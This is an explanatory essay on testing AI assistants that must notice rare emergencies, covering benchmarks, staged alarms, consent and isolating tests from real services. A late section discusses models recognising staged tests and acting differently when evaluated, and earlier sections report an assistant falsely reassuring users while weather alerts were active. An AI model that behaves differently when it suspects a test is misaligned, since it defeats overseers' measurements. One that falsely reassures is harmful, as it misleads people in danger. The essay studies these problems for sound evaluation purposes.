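Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven earlier evaluations. In those that mixed attacks or other anomalies with harmless cases, the anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The choice of harmless cases also mattered. The detector flagged 11.8 percent of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7 percent of deliberately difficult ones. If 2 percent of sessions were attacks, its precision (the share of flagged sessions that are attacks) could range from 11.7 percent with ordinary harmless sessions to 3.9 percent with difficult ones.

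Some harmless calls are difficult because they sound like emergencies, such as "Help, I'm dying here, the remote's gone again." A test made up entirely of these calls would greatly overstate how often the assistant raises false alarms, and one made up of questions about bins would understate it. The test should therefore include trivial calls in their natural proportions and report results for the alarming-sounding ones separately.

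### Time pressure and interruptions in Gaia2

Some benchmarks already test whether an agent notices events and acts in time. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps. Messages arrive while the agent is working, and the clock keeps running while the model thinks. In one task, the agent asks the user's colleagues who will order a cab, waits three minutes and orders one itself if nobody has replied. When timing matters, the agent may act at most five seconds early or 25 seconds late.

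Researchers can choose which events the software notifies the agent about. The low setting includes only the user's own messages. The medium setting, the default, adds emails, texts and changes to the calendar, orders and cab rides. The high setting includes everything. An agent can still find a message it wasn't notified about by checking the inbox. Running the same emergency at all three settings would help show whether an agent misjudged a message or never saw it.

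| Model | All tasks | Tasks where events change the plan | Time-limited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 42.1% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.2% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 37.8% | 42.1% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 17.5% | 7.3% |

GPT-5 with high reasoning had the best overall score but failed every time-limited task. When Froger and colleagues did not count its thinking time, it completed 34.4 percent of these tasks, so slowness caused many of the failures. They suggest quick, shallow reasoning for routine steps and slower reasoning only where a task needs it. In an emergency, the assistant could ask about the woman's arms first and reason about the cause while she answers.

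These scores are a poor guide to today's best models because the newest entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* date from September 2025. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a later result for DeepSeek-v3.2. The model completed 6 to 7 percent of a smaller version of the benchmark working alone and 11 to 12 percent with five copies.

More recent evidence suggests that agents still have some trouble with results that arrive while they work. *Async-RBench* (2026) compares nine agents when their helpers' results arrive one by one and in batches. All nine did worse when results arrived one by one, completing an average of 26.0 percent of tasks compared with 29.7 percent for batches. In some runs, the main agent finished before using results it needed. Making three of the agents rewrite their plans after every result helped only slightly.

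Gaia2's tasks state what the agent should watch for and what it may do about it, whereas nobody has told the agent to expect an emergency. The time-limited tasks also last no more than five minutes. An agent could even fail for responding well, because it passes only if it takes the same number of each kind of action as the reference answer. If it stopped to ring the woman's daughter during a task about groceries, it would fail.

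Researchers could build the missing test with the same software, which can fail a run if the agent doesn't take a required action by a deadline. In one scenario, the remark about the arm could arrive halfway through a grocery order, and the agent would have to ask a question or make a phone call within a minute to pass.

### What tests of proactive assistants leave out

A proactive assistant acts without being asked, as the woman's assistant would have to after a fall. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 143 everyday tasks, with another model playing the user. The assistant watches the user's phone and proposes help, such as adding soap to a shopping list after a flatmate texts that it has run out.

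The best two models succeeded in 42 percent of attempts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 60.8 percent of the tasks at least once in four runs but only 18.2 percent in all four. This inconsistency matters in an emergency, where the assistant gets one attempt. Nathani and colleagues also added two to six irrelevant notifications a minute. Claude's success rate held steady, while those of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 dropped when notifications were more frequent.

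This comes close to testing whether an assistant responds to an urgent message among trivial ones, but each run lasts at most ten turns. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge the lack of tasks that span several days and suggest adding safety-critical actions such as banking. They also treat fewer proposals as better, which suits shopping lists but would penalize an assistant for asking one extra question about an arm.

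*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell from the previous five minutes of computer activity that a person needs help. It uses more than 500 hours of real activity, mostly from students. In nearly every setup, between about 50 and 61 percent of the models' offers of help were correct. The benchmark counts a person as needing help only when they used an AI model, which happened in about a quarter of the recorded events. It would therefore count someone who is on the floor and can't reach the keyboard as not needing help.

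Two video benchmarks found opposite faults. In *ProactEgoMem* (2026), models meant to notify a user at the right moments caught up to 79.5 percent of them, but in almost every case fewer than 10 percent of their notifications were correct. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026), which includes accidents among its events, reports that models trained specifically to be proactive became too silent. The researchers suspect that the training contained far more examples of staying silent than of speaking up. If so, a model could learn to under-respond before the woman's first call, and an experiment that looked only for changes as she made more calls would not detect this.

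*ProEvent* (2026) reports separately how often an agent acts unnecessarily and how often it fails to act when it should. Any test for emergencies should do the same. None of these benchmarks includes a long routine followed by one rare event, so a high score on all of them would still leave the woman's question unanswered.

### Testing against real weather alerts

Weather warnings are a convenient substitute for household emergencies because an official record shows when each danger was real. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) logged US National Weather Service alerts as they happened, then replayed them to an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The set contained 69 cases with an active alert, 32 quiet ones and 16 outside the United States. The assistant gave false reassurance if it told the user there was no alert or no danger while an alert was active.

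| What the model received | False reassurance during alerts | Some alarm on quiet days |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and the product's full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts and neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 |
| No alerts, told to admit it could not see them | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 |

Access to the alerts removed false reassurance, but the model still worried people on quiet days. Most of those false alarms were mild. Counting only warnings of moderate severity or higher lowers the second row to 1 in 32 and the two rows without alerts to 15 in 32. Adding a sentence to the neutral instructions telling the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency cut the 28 false alarms to 10.

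Instructing the model to disclose what it couldn't see did not help. Its answers included the disclosure in 12 of the 69 cases and still described calm conditions in 31. The equivalent in the woman's home would be an assistant that tells her daughter all is well while its fall sensor is disconnected. Fadurudeen recommends that assistants distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked".

The study also shows how easily a test can mislead the person running it. With the instruction to admit the gap, a pilot found no false reassurance in 16 cases. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 percent, and the full study found 45 percent. An automatic search for telltale phrases caught only 4 of the 57 real cases that Fadurudeen found by reading all 342 responses. The search results had suggested that the instruction cut false reassurance from 21.7 to 5.8 percent.

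Hand scoring also has problems. Fadurudeen built the assistant and was the only person who scored it. Changing the scoring categories after a first pass lowered the full product's false-reassurance rate from 9.1 percent to zero. Anyone testing the woman's assistant should define a miss beforehand and have at least two people score the replies without knowing what came before each emergency.

Three alert cases are missing from the first row because the full product returned no answer for them. Fadurudeen traces this to the product's limit on reply length, which complicated cases nearly used up. A test for emergencies should count failed requests as misses, because leaving them out of the hit rate would hide this fault.

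Collecting real cases can also easily leave out the ones that develop fastest. The computer that logged the alerts for this set was asleep for 77 percent of the collection period, so it was most likely to miss short-lived warnings, such as those for tornadoes and flash floods. No alert in the set had the highest severity rating.

### Staging alarms on a ward and in a home

Only a live test shows whether a person comes, because replay tests just the model. Staging an alarm also avoids the long wait for a real one. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, summarises a study that simulated alarms for critically low oxygen in hospital units for children. Four things helped staff respond: a second notification, teamwork, being able to see the monitors from outside the room or at a central station, and already being at the bedside.

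Three of the four don't depend on one nurse reacting to one sound, so a test that timed only the assigned nurse would have missed a colleague who saw the monitor from the corridor. Similarly, a test of the woman's assistant should record when anyone responds, even if her daughter's phone was off and the neighbour went instead.

Simulations tend to put many emergencies into a short time. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* describes a realistic mock-up of a 20-bed ward in which 16 nurses tried a wearable aid for sorting alarms. Each 90-minute part had 30 alarms, and one in ten was important, compared with about 1 in 235 in Bonafide's second video study of nurses. Nurses who hear three important alarms in an hour and a half will expect the next one, so they probably respond faster in such a test than on an ordinary shift.

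It makes sense to split the woman's live test in two. To test the model's judgement, the software can copy the assistant's current context and notes, add a staged remark, and record the copy's response. It gives the copy imitation tools that record any request to phone someone and return a believable result. The woman hears nothing, and her real assistant never reads the remark. Three hundred homes could run 300 such tests in a day.

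The other half tests delivery by sending a real alert to the daughter once a month and timing her confirmation. Practice may make her faster, as fake threats inserted into X-ray images seem to do for airport security officers, in which case her results would not apply to families who never practise. Comparing many families' first and twelfth tests would show how large the effect is.

### Who has to agree?

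A hospital ethics board can let researchers stage unannounced alarms without each nurse's consent if they study the ward's response system, record no names and involve no real patients. That reasoning doesn't apply in a private home, because the woman is not an employee and the copied context contains five days of her conversation.

She should agree beforehand to what the software may copy, who may read it and for how long. She can agree to tests without knowing their dates, so they are still a surprise, and she should be able to stop them at any time. Her daughter and the neighbour need to agree separately, because their phones will ring. Families who volunteer are probably more attentive than average, so their response times will be shorter than those of most families.

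### What if the model recognises the test?

A model may recognize that an emergency is staged and respond differently. Suppose it recognizes 30 percent of staged emergencies as staged and handles all of those well, but misses 10 percent of the rest. The measured miss rate would be 7 percent, while the true rate is 10 percent. The test could also overstate the miss rate if the model takes no action on emergencies it recognizes as staged.

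Fadurudeen came across the second kind by accident. The Weather Service occasionally broadcasts test warnings, and all ten tsunami cases in an early version of the data were tests. The mistake was noticed because the model had correctly replied that one of them did not apply. Ignoring that warning was right because it carried signs of being a test, but a staged stroke should carry no such signs.

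Small regularities can reveal that test material is staged. Abbasi and colleagues used data that another language model had generated, and the text "2026" appeared in 74 percent of the harmless training sessions and 5 percent of the attacked ones. A detector that read the full text had an AUROC of 0.999 on that data but 0.520, barely better than guessing, on sessions from a different source. Likewise, if a doctor writes the emergencies and a model writes the trivial calls, an assistant could appear to recognise strokes when it is actually responding to the change of style.

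To make staged calls harder for the assistant to recognize, the same people should write both the emergencies and the trivial calls. They should pair each emergency with a similar but harmless call, such as "My arm's gone a bit stiff from the gardening, so I'll leave the crossword today". A separate reader can then try to pick out the staged calls from a mixture of staged and real ones. If the reader does better than chance, the staged calls need rewriting, though the assistant may still spot staged calls that the reader misses. The best material is what people said at the start of past emergencies, used with their permission.

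Researchers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and report results with and without the trials that contain them. This search misses trials in which the model recognizes the test but doesn't write about it.

### Keeping staged emergencies away from real services

An assistant that responds well to a staged stroke will try to call an ambulance. Telling it not to call would reveal the test, and it might call anyway, so the software that places calls should block the call instead. During a test, that software should be able to reach only the numbers of people who have agreed to take part, and a simulated phone tool should answer calls to any other number.

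Labelling a message as a test works only if every program that handles it checks the label. The Weather Service marks its test warnings with the status "Test", but the assistant that Fadurudeen studied did not check the status, so it could have passed a test warning to a user as real. The daughter could also take a test as real and call an ambulance as soon as she sees the alert, which is another reason to end each test the moment she confirms.

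The opposite mistake, treating a real emergency as a test, is more dangerous. If a monthly test put the whole assistant into test mode for an hour, the woman would have a real emergency during a test about once in 200 years. Across 10,000 homes like hers, the software would block about 50 real calls for help a year. The test label should apply only to the staged message and the alerts it triggers, while everything the woman herself says goes through as usual.
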